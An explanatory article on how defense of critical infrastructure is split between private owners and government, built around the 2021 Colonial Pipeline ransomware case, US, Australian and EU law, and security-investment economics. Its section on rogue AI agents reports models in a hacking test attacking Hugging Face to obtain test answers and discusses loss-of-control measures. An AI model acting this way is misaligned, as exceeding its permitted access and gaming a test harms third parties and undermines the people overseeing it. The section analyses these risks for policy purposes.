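# Division of defensive labor between private infrastructure owners and state agencies

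## Who does what when infrastructure is attacked?

Critical infrastructure means systems and assets whose loss would seriously harm a country's security, economy, or public health or safety, such as power grids, waterworks, hospitals, fuel pipelines and payment networks. In many countries, companies own much of this infrastructure, and governments expect them to protect it and keep it running. Governments reserve policing, intelligence and the use of force for themselves. When a company's pipeline or power grid is attacked, the owner and the state therefore both respond at once, with very different powers.

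The American definition of critical infrastructure comes from a law Congress passed shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for legislators, traces how officials have applied it since. Federal agencies now sort critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. In May 2021, the government's list of priority assets had 1,404 entries, including 88 in the top tier.

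An owner is a company or public body that owns or runs infrastructure, such as a railroad company or a city water department. According to *Critical Infrastructure Owners and Operators*, a training page from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, owners generally guard their facilities against physical and cyber attack, build in redundancy, and keep plans for operating in an emergency. FEMA asks them to keep the public good in mind but presents spending on these measures as part of "prudent business planning".

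Some of this work is protection, which makes an attack less likely to succeed. For example, a login can require a code from the employee's phone as well as a password. Other work builds resilience, the ability to keep an essential service going, or restore it quickly, when part of the system fails. A utility can do this by storing spare transformers. The Congressional Research Service finds both ideas in the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. Allied planners looked for the few factories whose loss would cripple the Axis economy. They had trouble finding them, and raids that hit their targets often achieved less than the planners hoped because the enemy's economy as a whole absorbed the loss.

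Hardening covers both protection and resilience, when an owner does the work on its own systems: patching software, separating the office network from the one that runs the machinery, keeping backups. (The Congressional Research Service uses the word more narrowly, for countermeasures that an owner adds to a particular asset, such as shielding the exposed conductors at a substation against an electromagnetic pulse.)

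Containment means stopping an intruder inside systems the defender controls, by isolating or rebuilding machines or revoking credentials. For example, a hospital contains an attack when it unplugs an infected server. Interdiction means finding and stopping an attacker on systems the defender does not own, as when police take over the server a gang rents to run its operations. The distinction depends on who owns the machine, not on how drastic the action is. Containment can be drastic too, as the best-known American case shows.

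### The Colonial Pipeline attack

Colonial Pipeline Company moves gasoline, diesel and jet fuel through about 5,500 miles of pipe from Gulf Coast refineries to New York Harbor, supplying nearly half of the fuel the East Coast consumes. In May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide got into the company's office network and planted ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell back the key. The group got in through an old remote-access account that the company had not meant to keep in use. The account required only a password, as chief executive Joseph Blount conceded in the hearing printed as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). The committee's chairman said that the intruders had copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours before encrypting anything.

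Blount (2021), in *Testimony of Joseph Blount*, told a House committee that just before 5:00 a.m. on May 7, a Colonial Pipeline employee found a ransom note and told the control room supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. The shutdown began at about 5:55, and by 6:10 staff had confirmed that the whole pipeline was closed, with its roughly 260 delivery points in 13 states and Washington, D.C. Colonial did not yet know how far the attackers had got, and feared that the malware would spread from its office network to the one that controls the pipeline. By Blount's account it did not, so the fuel stopped because of Colonial's decision to shut down. That decision cut off half the East Coast's fuel supply, but it counted as containment because Colonial owned the pipeline.

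Colonial also decided by itself whether to pay the ransom. Blount told the senators he had known that the FBI discourages ransom payments, but he understood the decision to be "solely ours as a private company". Colonial hired negotiators on the evening of May 7 and paid 75 bitcoins, about $4.4 million, the next day. The decryption key it received worked "to some degree", but most of the recovery was slower and more physical. Colonial brought in the security firm Mandiant and within hours was running some local lines by hand. Its employees drove over 29,000 miles to inspect the pipeline. All lines began returning to service on the evening of May 12, though seven finance systems stayed down until the week of the June hearings. HSToday reported that a White House official said in the first days that the company had "not asked for cyber support" from the federal government.

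The government still did a lot, mostly things that Colonial had no power to do. On the first morning, the company called the FBI, which brought in the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that advises owners on security. The FBI then sent other owners an alert with the technical traces of the attack so that they could look for the same intruder on their own networks.

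Washington could not reopen the pipeline, but it could lift rules that kept other people from moving fuel. The White House's *The Biden-Harris Administration Has Launched an All-of-Government Effort* (2021) lists the measures up to May 11:

- The Environmental Protection Agency let three states and Washington, D.C., sell gasoline that did not meet the local air-quality standard, at first for a week. Later the same day, S&P Global (2021) reported, the agency widened the waiver to 12 states and extended it to May 31.
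- The Department of Transportation suspended the limits on truckers' working hours for fuel deliveries, in the end across 18 states and Washington, D.C.
- The federal pipeline regulator promised not to penalize Colonial for using emergency staff who lacked the usual qualifications and drug tests. It also helped the company get one main line running by hand on May 10, according to USDOT (2021).
- The energy regulator stood ready to order Colonial to give some deliveries priority over others.

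On the night of May 12, the Secretary of Homeland Security also waived the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels, for a single company (White House, *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki on Restart of Colonial Pipeline*, 2021). The department soon approved a waiver for a second company (Department of Homeland Security, 2021). In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021), the president estimated the combined effect of the emergency measures at enough gasoline to fill the tanks of more than 5 million vehicles. This was the administration's own estimate, made during the shortage.

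The pursuit of the attackers took longer. On June 7 a federal magistrate judge in California signed a seizure warrant, and the Department of Justice announced that it had seized 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins. Investigators had traced most of the payment on Bitcoin's public ledger to an address for which the FBI held the private key, roughly the password. The department did not explain how the FBI got the key. The seized coins made up 85% of the ransom but, at $2.3 million, only about half of its original dollar value, because the price of bitcoin had dropped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) cited the tracing firm Elliptic, which took the 85% to be the share of the affiliate who carried out the attack; DarkSide, which supplied the software, would have kept the rest.

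The state recovered a good part of the payment a month after it was made. This hurt the attackers but did not shorten the outage. It was not quite interdiction either, because it took their money but left their machines alone. Biden said that the criminals lived in Russia and that his government was talking to Moscow about them. When a reporter asked, he said he was not ruling out a retaliatory cyberattack to shut them down.

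### Ownership and public authority

The government and Colonial described the split in much the same way at the time. "Private entities are in charge of their own cybersecurity," Biden said on May 13, adding that he could not dictate what companies did about it. Within weeks, however, a federal agency was requiring pipeline companies to report attacks. His homeland security adviser called companies like Colonial "the first line of defense", SC Media reported. Blount told the senators that a company can look after its own facilities but cannot pressure foreign governments that harbor criminals. In the speech announcing the seizure, published by the Department of Justice as *DAG Monaco Delivers Remarks at Press Conference on Darkside Attack*, the Deputy Attorney General said that prosecutors would go after the attackers' money and that business leaders should "invest the resources now" in their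 own defenses.

| Task | Who did it in 2021 | By what right |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening the network beforehand | Colonial | Ownership |
| Containing the intruder by shutting the line | Colonial | Ownership |
| Deciding whether to pay | Colonial | Ownership, within sanctions law |
| Restoring service | Colonial, with hired specialists | Ownership |
| Lifting rules to ease the shortage | Federal and state agencies | Public authority: emergency powers |
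| Tracing and seizing the ransom | FBI and federal prosecutors | Public authority: a judge's warrant |
| Pressing the country where the attackers live | The president | Public authority: foreign relations |

In the Colonial Pipeline case, whoever had the authority to do a task was mostly also able to do it. Colonial's staff knew which valves they could work by hand, and no federal agency did. Prosecutors could get a warrant, which a pipeline company cannot, and a company that breaks into an attacker's computers without the state's authority usually commits a crime. But each side also relied on the other. The regulator's staff helped Colonial run its pipeline, and the Justice Department partly credited Colonial's quick call to the FBI for the recovery of the ransom money.

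### The proposal for rogue AI agents

DarkSide was a group of people with a payment address and a country of residence, but an attacker could also be software that nobody sent.

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing its own actions and using tools. An agent assigned to secure a company's network decides which machines to scan, writes the code it needs and installs the fixes. A non-agentic tool answers, predicts, checks or proposes, and leaves every action to a person or a fixed procedure. For the same network, it would list the weak points, and an engineer would decide what to do about them.

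*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for building non-agentic AI. It presents a research plan for a "Scientist AI" that would explain what it observes and attach probabilities to its answers, without goals of its own in the world. The system could serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely an AI agent's proposed action is to cause harm. The action would go ahead only if the risk was below a limit that people had chosen. The plan sets a stricter standard than the everyday sense of "non-agentic tool", which includes a chatbot that only answers questions, though its developer may well have trained the underlying model to act. Bengio and colleagues want the absence of goals to come from the training itself.

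A rogue AI agent is one that takes harmful actions that no person responsible for it intended or can readily stop. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* recounts the usual example. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a test of their hacking skills had attacked another company, Hugging Face, to get the test answers.

Official documents mostly use the term "loss of control", but they define it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar wording, "no clear path to regaining control". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu drafted in July 2026, has a much lower threshold. It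 requires only that a system pursue a goal its developer or operator did not intend, outside structured testing, a condition that might exclude the Hugging Face attack. The term "rogue AI agent" falls somewhere in between, because it requires harm but the episode can be over in a day. Experts disagree widely about how likely the extreme cases are, but that disagreement matters less for the smaller ones, which have already happened.

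The proposal is to divide the work of defending against such agents as it was divided in the Colonial case. Owners everywhere would harden their systems with the help of AI tools that do not act on their own. The state would remain responsible for finding rogue agents and stopping them on other people's machines.

Limiting owners to hardening their own systems is appealing because hardening works without anyone knowing who or what the attacker is. Closing Colonial Pipeline's forgotten account would have blocked that route for a gang and an AI agent alike. A tool that can only propose fixes is also unlikely to become a rogue agent inside a power station. And if thousands of owners each sent out tools to chase intruders across networks they did not own, those tools would probably interfere with each other and with bystanders.

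The closest published version is by Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*. He writes that infrastructure hardening "can begin immediately", as can circuit-breakers, automatic cut-offs like the ones that halt trading on a stock exchange. Against an AI system that works to undermine human control, he wants escalating measures, from closer monitoring to shutting down power and production, and preparing those would require national-security authorization. He calls all of these measures "containment", but many would fall on data centers and networks that belong to somebody else, and so count as interdiction in the sense used above. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, name similar tasks but assign them all to governments, which they say should develop the means to degrade a rogue cyber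 agent and pay for resilient infrastructure with analogue backups. On the tools themselves, the survey *SoK* (2026) does not rule out agents, but recommends that for high-risk or irreversible actions in infrastructure, AI should by default have limited, reversible authority and a human fallback.

The proposal assumes that owners will harden their infrastructure enough, that non-agentic tools are adequate for the work, and that the state can interdict in time.

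Infrastructure owners need enough security to protect the public as well as their shareholders. The public includes people like the drivers who couldn't find gasoline during the Colonial Pipeline shutdown in May 2021. Small owners need enough security too, because an attacker that can try every owner's systems needs to find only one that is poorly defended.

With adequate tools, defenders could find and fix weaknesses about as fast as an AI agent can find and exploit them, while a person or a fixed procedure carried out every defensive step. Colonial Pipeline's staff shut down the pipeline a little over an hour after finding the ransom note.

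Interdiction is in time if it happens before the agent has done most of its damage or copied itself somewhere else. The Justice Department was able to recover most of DarkSide's coins 31 days after the attack because the coins were still there.

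## How is the division written into law?

Hardening infrastructure against rogue AI agents would depend on thousands of owners doing the work, so it matters whether anyone can require them to do it. For most of the past three decades, the US government has mainly asked owners to act voluntarily. Presidential directives set out who protects what, but they bind federal agencies, not companies. For example, a president can tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to help waterworks with their security, but requiring a waterworks to buy a better lock takes a law, or a rule that an agency issues under one.

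### Asking owners to help

President Clinton signed the first of these directives, *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63*, in May 1998. He wanted the country to be able, within five years, to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attack, and he preferred owners to take part voluntarily. Agencies were to rely first on market incentives and encourage owners to provide the "maximum feasible security". They could regulate only where the market had materially failed to protect Americans' health, safety or well-being, and even then they had to consider alternatives such as financial incentives. Defense, foreign affairs, intelligence and law enforcement remained chiefly federal jobs. Colonial Pipeline and the government split the work in much the same way in 2021.

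The voluntary effort started slowly. According to the Congressional Research Service, when a commission chartered by Congress reviewed the effort in December 2000, the centers where companies were supposed to share warnings were "still embryonic", and the official coordinating the program had no authority over budgets.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the federal government created the Department of Homeland Security, and President Bush's request for infrastructure protection rose from $2.6 billion for 2002 to $12.2 billion for 2004. But the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-7* (2003) still directed agencies to "collaborate" with owners and "encourage" them to manage their risks. The Justice Department and the FBI remained responsible for investigating and prosecuting attacks.

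Bush also wanted to know which assets mattered most, but identifying them proved difficult. The department's database grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, including petting zoos and water parks, according to the Congressional Research Service.

President Obama replaced Bush's directive in February 2013 with Presidential Policy Directive 21, which dropped the search for critical assets and put resilience first. Under the new directive, infrastructure should withstand "all hazards", including hurricanes as well as terrorism, and recover quickly. The White House described owners as "uniquely positioned to manage risks to their individual operations and assets" and to work out how to make them more secure. Owners were thus left to choose the security measures as well as carry them out. The Department of Homeland Security was to study the dependencies between sectors, which no single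 owner can see.

### The rule of thumb for an owner's share

*National Strategy for the Physical Protection of Critical Infrastructures and Key Assets* (Bush, 2003), published some months before Bush's directive, comes closest to an official answer on how much a company should spend before the rest becomes the government's responsibility. Bush observed that most companies weigh what they know about the risk against what is "economically justifiable and sustainable in a competitive marketplace", and look to the government for help when a threat exceeds what they could handle with reasonable extra spending. He promised that the federal government would then work with owners to protect nationally critical assets and any asset facing a specific, imminent threat.

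FEMA's training page *Owners and Operators Critical Infrastructure Security-Related Activities* still repeats this formula almost word for word. It adds that owners may also rely on government, or on joint efforts with other owners, for risks "outside of their property". The division therefore depends on both the owner's budget and the boundary of the owner's land.

By this rule, a company that runs fuel terminals pays for backups and login codes because an outage would cost it more. It does not pay for a team that could keep out a foreign intelligence service, because its competitors don't, and its customers would switch to them if it raised prices to cover the cost.

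The rule is a weak guide to who should do what. It began as a description of how companies behave, so by its standard a company can hardly do too little. It also doesn't specify who decides when further spending stops being reasonable. In practice the company decides until something goes wrong, and its budget reflects its own losses, which can be much smaller than the public's.

### Binding rules after 2021

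The federal government had long regulated some owners closely. Nuclear plants have long needed a license, and large power companies had faced mandatory cybersecurity standards for more than a decade by the time of the Colonial Pipeline attack. The Transportation Security Administration already had the power to regulate pipelines too, but the Congressional Research Service notes that for years it preferred to develop voluntary standards with the industry.

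The Colonial attack ended that, and in May 2021 the agency issued its first directive, which required pipeline companies to report incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and assess their own weaknesses. A second, in July, ordered specific protective measures. Companies complained that it was too rigid, and a year later the agency rewrote it to specify results. A company now had to separate its office network from its pipeline controls well enough that a problem in one would not stop the other, but it could choose how. If Colonial's managers had been sure their networks were separated this way, they might not have needed to shut the line.

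President Biden then tried to make this the general approach. His *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), usually called NSM-22, kept owners "primarily responsible" for the security of their own assets but made setting and enforcing minimum requirements a primary responsibility of the federal government. Biden thought voluntary measures had reduced risk, but not by enough. He directed agencies to use their regulatory powers and to draft requests to Congress where those powers were insufficient. Agencies could also attach security conditions to federal grants and contracts. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) describes this as a shift away from the approach Clinton had established.

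The federal government's duties changed much less. In a significant cyber incident, Biden had the FBI lead the response to the attacker, the Director of National Intelligence lead on intelligence, and CISA lead the federal help for victims. The Defense Department was to support the defense of infrastructure as part of its national defense mission.

A memorandum could not give agencies legal powers they lacked. The EPA had already met this limit in 2023, when it told states to check cybersecurity during regular inspections of waterworks. Three states and two water industry associations sued, and the agency withdrew the instruction that October. The program that required high-risk chemical plants to guard against terrorists lapsed in July 2023. The Congressional Research Service reports that the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the bill was blocked in the Senate. The plants' security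 measures became voluntary.

### The turn toward the states

President Trump's Executive Order 14239, of March 18, 2025, made it federal policy for state and local governments and individuals to play a larger part in preparing for disasters and attacks. The order is about preparedness, so it did not change who is responsible for policing, intelligence and defense. It gave infrastructure owners no new duties. Five days earlier, the Department of Homeland Security had shut down the advisory council that let companies and agencies discuss infrastructure risks in confidence.

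The order also required Trump's national security advisor to recommend by September 2025 whether to revise, rescind or replace Biden's memorandum. A new national resilience strategy was due in June 2025 and a national register of risks that December. As of February 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find neither document and did not know whether the advisor had delivered the recommendations.

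The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) lists two more documents, both from March 2026: an order against cybercrime and fraud, and a *Cyber Strategy for America* that sets out the president's priorities. It does not describe either as a replacement for NSM-22. The presidential memorandum of August 2026, which creates a program for vetted companies to run cyber operations under federal control, is about pursuing attackers. Biden's memorandum therefore still seems to be the basic statement of who protects what, although the current administration wants the federal government to do less of the protecting.

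It is doubtful that states can take over. When federal officials asked them to nominate critical assets, several replied that they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if complex systems failed. The administration's budget request for 2026 would have cut CISA from 3,294 full-time positions to 2,324, though Congress was resisting part of the cut in early 2026. One advisory firm quoted by the Congressional Research Service expects property owners, residents, businesses and their insurers to absorb whatever state and local governments leave undone. If so, the owners' share of the work has grown without a rule assigning it to them.

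### Enemies of the United States

American law divides responsibility for defense most clearly in the case of nuclear power plants. In the 1960s, Florida Power & Light applied to build two reactors at Turkey Point, south of Miami. Paul Siegel objected, arguing that the company should have to protect them against an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission, which licensed reactors at the time, refused to consider this, and in 1967 it made this refusal a general rule, now 10 CFR 50.13. Under the rule, a license applicant need not include design features or other measures specifically to protect the plant against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

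The commission reasoned that no practicable reactor design could withstand the full range of modern weapons. It also reasoned that defending the country against enemies was the job of the military and the internal security agencies, and that power plants, like everything else, depend on them for protection.

In *Siegel v. AEC* (1968), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected Siegel's challenge and accepted that the commission could leave enemy attack out of licensing. The judges read the Atomic Energy Act's instruction to consider the "common defense and security" as a concern with keeping nuclear material and secrets out of the wrong hands. They found no sign that Congress had wanted electric companies to make their plants able to withstand attack by a foreign power.

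Yet nuclear plants are among the most heavily guarded private sites in the country, because a second rule requires each plant's own guards to be able to defeat a specified kind of attack, called the "design basis threat". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over licensing in 1975, defines that threat. The published outline, revised in 2007, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill and to die, carry automatic weapons and explosives, may come from several directions at once, and may have help from an insider. It also includes truck bombs, boat bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are secret. The commission tests the guards with a mock assault at least every three years.

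The 1967 exemption classifies attacks by who the attacker is, while the design basis threat classifies them by what the attacker can do. Guards can judge an attacker's capabilities more easily than his affiliation, and they should not have to establish whether he works for a foreign government before shooting back. In effect, the plant must defend itself up to the level set by the design basis threat, and the exemption leaves attacks of a military kind to the state.

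The commission sets that level according to what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to defend against. After September 11, the consumer group Public Citizen, the local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace and the state of New York wanted the commission to include attacks from the air. The commission declined, and the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld its decision in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The court accepted that the military and the aviation security agencies are responsible for stopping a hijacked plane, while the plant has to limit the damage if one hits. The same year, the commission separately began requiring designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner crash.

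This test is awkwardly circular. Attackers do not limit their plans to what a private company can reasonably afford, and nobody is assigned to stop an attack that exceeds the guards' limit until the state arrives. The test also gives the industry a reason to argue for a low limit. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that the NRC's staff had removed some weapons from a draft threat after the industry objected, which created at least an appearance of influence. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to rewrite its rules within 18 months and to reduce unnecessary burdens in reactor security.

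The plant's owner would be responsible for defending against a rogue AI agent, if the 1967 wording means what it appears to. An agent that nobody sent is neither a foreign government nor, on an ordinary reading, a "person". Cyberattacks are also part of the design basis threat, whoever launches them, and since 2009 a separate rule has required plants to protect their safety and security computers against them. The exemption would apply more naturally to an agent that a hostile state had released on purpose, though a plant's engineers probably could not tell the two apart in the first hours of an attack.

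Few other owners have even this much guidance. A waterworks, for example, has no published description of which attackers it must be able to defeat and which it may leave to the government.

### Australia and the European Union

Australia's government can go further than the US government and take over defensive work inside an owner's systems. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, owners in sectors from energy to food must register their assets, and many must run a risk management program and submit a board-approved report on it each year. The government can designate some assets "systems of national significance" and require additional measures for them, such as exercises and vulnerability assessments.

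Parliament added the last-resort powers in 2021. In a serious cyber incident, the home affairs minister can authorize orders for the owner to hand over information or to take a particular action. If that will not work, the minister can authorize the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, to step in. The main conditions are strict:

- The incident threatens Australia's social or economic stability, its defense or its national security.
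- The owner is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps to deal with it.
- Ordering the owner to act would not be a practical and effective response.
- The prime minister and the defense minister both agree.

The agency may then install software on the owner's computers, change or delete data, and disconnect machines. This power lets the state carry out containment itself, but it does not extend to the attacker's machines. While the bill was before Parliament, Microsoft objected that officials with incomplete knowledge of a company's technology could make an incident worse. The objection is serious, because Colonial's recovery depended heavily on employees who knew the pipeline. The legal conditions partly address this concern, because the agency can intervene only where the people who know the system have failed or refused.

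The closest equivalent in American law is narrower. In a grid security emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order power companies to take emergency measures, according to the Congressional Research Service. The companies' own staff would still carry them out.

The European Union relies on legal duties backed by fines. Its December 2022 NIS2 directive covers cybersecurity at medium-sized and large organizations, and some smaller ones, in 18 sectors. Member states must require these organizations to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and the directive lists a minimum that includes backups, incident handling, supplier security and, where appropriate, stronger logins. A company's directors must approve the measures and can be liable if the company breaks the rules. For the more critical group of companies, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover,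 whichever is higher.

Cost is a factor under NIS2, as it is in the American rule of thumb, but a company must also consider how likely and how severe incidents are, including their effects on society and the economy. At least as written, then, the European law takes the public's losses into account when setting the owner's share of defense.

A companion law, the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) directive, deals with everything other than cybersecurity, from floods to sabotage. It required governments to identify their critical entities by July 2026. Those entities must assess their risks and take measures to withstand them, and each government sets its own penalties. Unlike the American nuclear rule, the directive has no general exemption for enemy attack, and the assessments must cover hostile threats, including terrorism. Both directives leave national security and law enforcement to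 the member states.

NIS2 is binding, but it takes effect through national law. The 27 EU governments were supposed to write it into theirs by October 2024. In May 2025, the European Commission sent formal warnings to 19 of them for not reporting that they had fully done so.

### Do private companies own 85% of it?

Americans often justify their lighter regulation by saying that private companies own 85% of the infrastructure. The director of the FBI and Senator Angus King both cited the figure in the days around the Colonial attack. In *Is It Really 85 Percent?* (2021), Paul Rosenzweig, a lawyer and former Homeland Security official, tried to trace its source and found officials quoting one another. A 2011 FEMA report cited a 2009 GAO report, which attributed the figure to the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department.

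The search for the figure's origin ended at the *National Strategy for Homeland Security* of July 2002, which gives no source for it. Two earlier official studies, from 1997 and January 2001, were the most likely to contain a real count, but neither includes the number. Rosenzweig thought it was a good-faith estimate with no data behind it. A colleague told him that officials had deliberately left it out of a later government review for that reason.

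Bush's own documents were vaguer and less likely to be wrong. In his February 2003 strategy, Bush wrote that the private sector owned "the lion's share" of critical infrastructure. That December, the White House made the much weaker claim that the private sector and state or local governments together owned the majority.

A true figure would depend on what one counts. The consultant Dale Peterson describes a study by Azrilyant, Sidun and Dolashvili, then students at George Washington University, that covered water, non-nuclear energy, and food and agriculture. They counted both the share of companies in private hands and the share of people those companies serve. The results can point in opposite directions. Rosenzweig (2022), in *Turns Out It Is Not 85 Percent*, who had advised the students, quotes their example from Florida: private owners have 77% of the utilities, but the publicly owned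 23% serve 92% of the population. (These are presumably water utilities, since private companies supply most of Florida's electricity.)

Despite this, the 85% figure is still in use. Security Magazine states it as fact in an article that also counts eighteen critical sectors, two more than the current official list. It is reasonable to say that companies own much of America's infrastructure, and nearly all of it in some sectors, but the 85% figure has no known basis.

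Even if the figure were right, it would not follow that government can hardly require security from systems it does not own, though Dale Peterson notes that this is the usual implication. Many American reactors are private, and the government tells their owners how to guard the plants. The laws Congress has written limit the EPA's authority over a waterworks, whether a company or a city owns it.

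### Who is accountable under a partnership?

American officials have called the arrangement a "partnership" since 1998, but some scholars think the word hides more than it explains. Governments first took up such partnerships to save money, for example by having a company build and run a road. In those projects, the government can check what it gets for its money. *Public–Private Partnerships Are No Silver Bullet* (2009), by Myriam Dunn Cavelty and Manuel Suter, argues that security is different because a government cannot pass on its responsibility for its citizens' safety, and a company's interest in security extends only as far as its business interest.

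In *Public–Private Partnerships in National Cyber-Security Strategies* (2016), Madeline Carr found that politicians in Britain and the United States called partnership with private companies central to national security but were reluctant to claim the authority to tell those companies what to do. Companies accepted responsibility for their own systems as far as it made commercial sense, but not for national security. Each side could therefore believe that the other was responsible for the remaining risk.

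The US Congressional Research Service cites a 2011 study in which many infrastructure owners believed that the government would, or should, cover the costs to society if terrorists disabled their facilities. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that, of the federal agencies responsible for infrastructure sectors, only the EPA had procedures to track whether its partnership efforts were effective.

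Defenders of partnership can reply that owners know their systems best, so an official who dictated every measure would often choose the wrong one. Dunn Cavelty and Suter also wanted to keep cooperation. They proposed that governments steer networks of owners by setting goals and incentives and linking the networks together, and leave the daily work to the members.

Cooperation and regulation can also support each other. The Congressional Research Service observes that voluntary security partnerships in the American oil and gas industry have been most active in heavily regulated segments such as offshore drilling. The less regulated onshore segment does not seem to have produced anything comparable. This is a single industry, and offshore companies may cooperate more for other reasons, such as the greater danger of the work. Still, the pattern counts against the old American assumption that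 regulation would discourage voluntary cooperation.

The newer laws answer much of Carr's criticism by identifying who is responsible. A pipeline company has a cybersecurity coordinator whom the government can call, an Australian board approves the annual report, and a European director can be held liable. These rules cover only the owner's duties, however. American presidents have promised to share intelligence, to "collaborate" and to "support", but no directive since 1998 gives an owner a right to federal help once a threat exceeds the owner's means.

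## Will owners protect enough if left to themselves?

An owner's security budget reflects the losses it expects to bear, but part of the damage from a breach, the external cost, falls on other people. Colonial Pipeline, for example, did not bear the cost of the hours that drivers spent looking for gasoline after the breach in May 2021. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), warned that external costs may lead companies to spend too little on cybersecurity, and that breaches at infrastructure companies may do especially large damage to the wider economy. This underinvestment, which the council called "rational", can occur even when a company estimates its own losses correctly.

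### How large is the gap?

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents a widely cited model of how much a company should spend on security. In the model, each extra dollar lowers the chance of a breach by less than the dollar before it. The company should therefore keep spending until the next dollar reduces its expected loss by only one dollar.

Suppose a waterworks is sure to face an attack this year, and the attack succeeds with probability 0.5/(1 + z), where z is the extra security spending in millions of dollars. If it spends nothing extra, the risk is 50%. The first million halves the risk to 25%, and the second lowers it only to about 17%.

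A breach would cost the waterworks $10 million. Its managers want the lowest sum of spending and expected loss, in millions:

z + 10 × 0.5/(1 + z) = z + 5/(1 + z)

Once the waterworks has spent z million dollars, the next dollar reduces expected loss by 5/(1 + z)² dollars. Spending should stop where this equals 1, so (1 + z)² = 5 and z = √5 − 1, or about 1.24. The waterworks therefore spends about $1.24 million and still faces a 22% risk of a breach.

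Now suppose that the breach would also cost other people $40 million, because hospitals would have to move patients and restaurants would have to close. The full loss is $50 million, and the next dollar spent saves 25/(1 + z)² dollars. The best amount to spend is now $4 million, which leaves a 10% risk of a breach.

| Security spending | Risk of a breach | Owner's spending plus expected loss | Expected loss to others | Total |
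|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | $5.0 million | $20.0 million | $25.0 million |
| $1.24 million (best for the owner) | 22% | $3.5 million | $8.9 million | $12.4 million |
| $4 million (best for everyone together) | 10% | $5.0 million | $4.0 million | $9.0 million |

Moving from the owner's preferred level of spending to the level that is best for everyone saves $3.4 million in total but costs the owner about $1.5 million. With these numbers, an owner that spends the full $4 million ends up exactly as badly off as one that spends nothing. Managers who answer to shareholders or ratepayers would find that spending hard to justify.

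Gordon and Loeb are best known for proving that, for two broad families of breach probabilities, a company's best spending never exceeds 1/e, about 37%, of the loss it would expect without that spending. For the formula above, the limit is 25% of the expected loss. The waterworks' expected loss is $5 million, so its $1.24 million in spending is just below that limit. Their university's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007) summarized the lesson as spending only a small fraction of the expected loss.

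A manager could easily misuse this ceiling as a cap on the security budget. The ceiling is a share of expected losses, so it depends on whose losses are counted. The $4 million that would be best for everyone is 16% of everyone's expected loss but 80% of the owner's.

The ceiling also assumes that the company is risk-neutral, meaning it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million like a certain loss of $1 million. The company must already have basic security, so that improvements bring no large start-up cost, and its spending must not affect how often attackers try. Gordon and Loeb also excluded catastrophic losses and wrote that they did not intend the model for national or public assets. The model can help explain why an infrastructure owner spends too little, but it is not suitable for setting a power grid's security budget.

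The 37% ceiling does not always hold, even under Gordon and Loeb's own conditions. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed cases where the best spending is close to 50% of the expected loss. Without one of the technical requirements, it can come close to 100%. In the basic version of these cases, spending a fixed sum removes the weakness entirely, as when a company can disconnect a machine.

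A less famous result in the same paper may matter more for old infrastructure. In one of Gordon and Loeb's two models of how spending reduces risk, a highly vulnerable system is so expensive to protect that the company does best to spend nothing on extra security. In their example with $400,000 at stake, extra security pays only if an attack's chance of success is between about 10% and 70%. The owner of a plant full of controllers that can't be patched might therefore reasonably spend nothing on protecting them. Counting the public's losses as well would widen the range in which protection pays.

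### Unprotected neighbors

An owner's risk also depends on what other owners do. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) illustrates this with airline baggage. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. The bag containing the bomb had started in Malta and reached the plane in London via Frankfurt, and nobody inspected it at either transfer. Even if Pan Am had screened every bag its own passengers checked in, it would have missed this one.

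The simplest version of their model has two airlines. An airline that does not screen bags has a probability p of loading a bomb that destroys its own plane, and a probability q of passing one to the other airline. A destroyed plane costs L. Screening costs c and removes the risk from an airline's own bags, but not the risk from the other airline's bags.

If the other airline screens, screening makes a plane completely safe. This is worth pL, so an airline will screen if c < pL. If the other airline does not screen, its bag may destroy the plane anyway, and screening helps only when that does not happen. Screening is then worth p(1 − q)L, so the airline will screen only if c < p(1 − q)L, which is a lower threshold.

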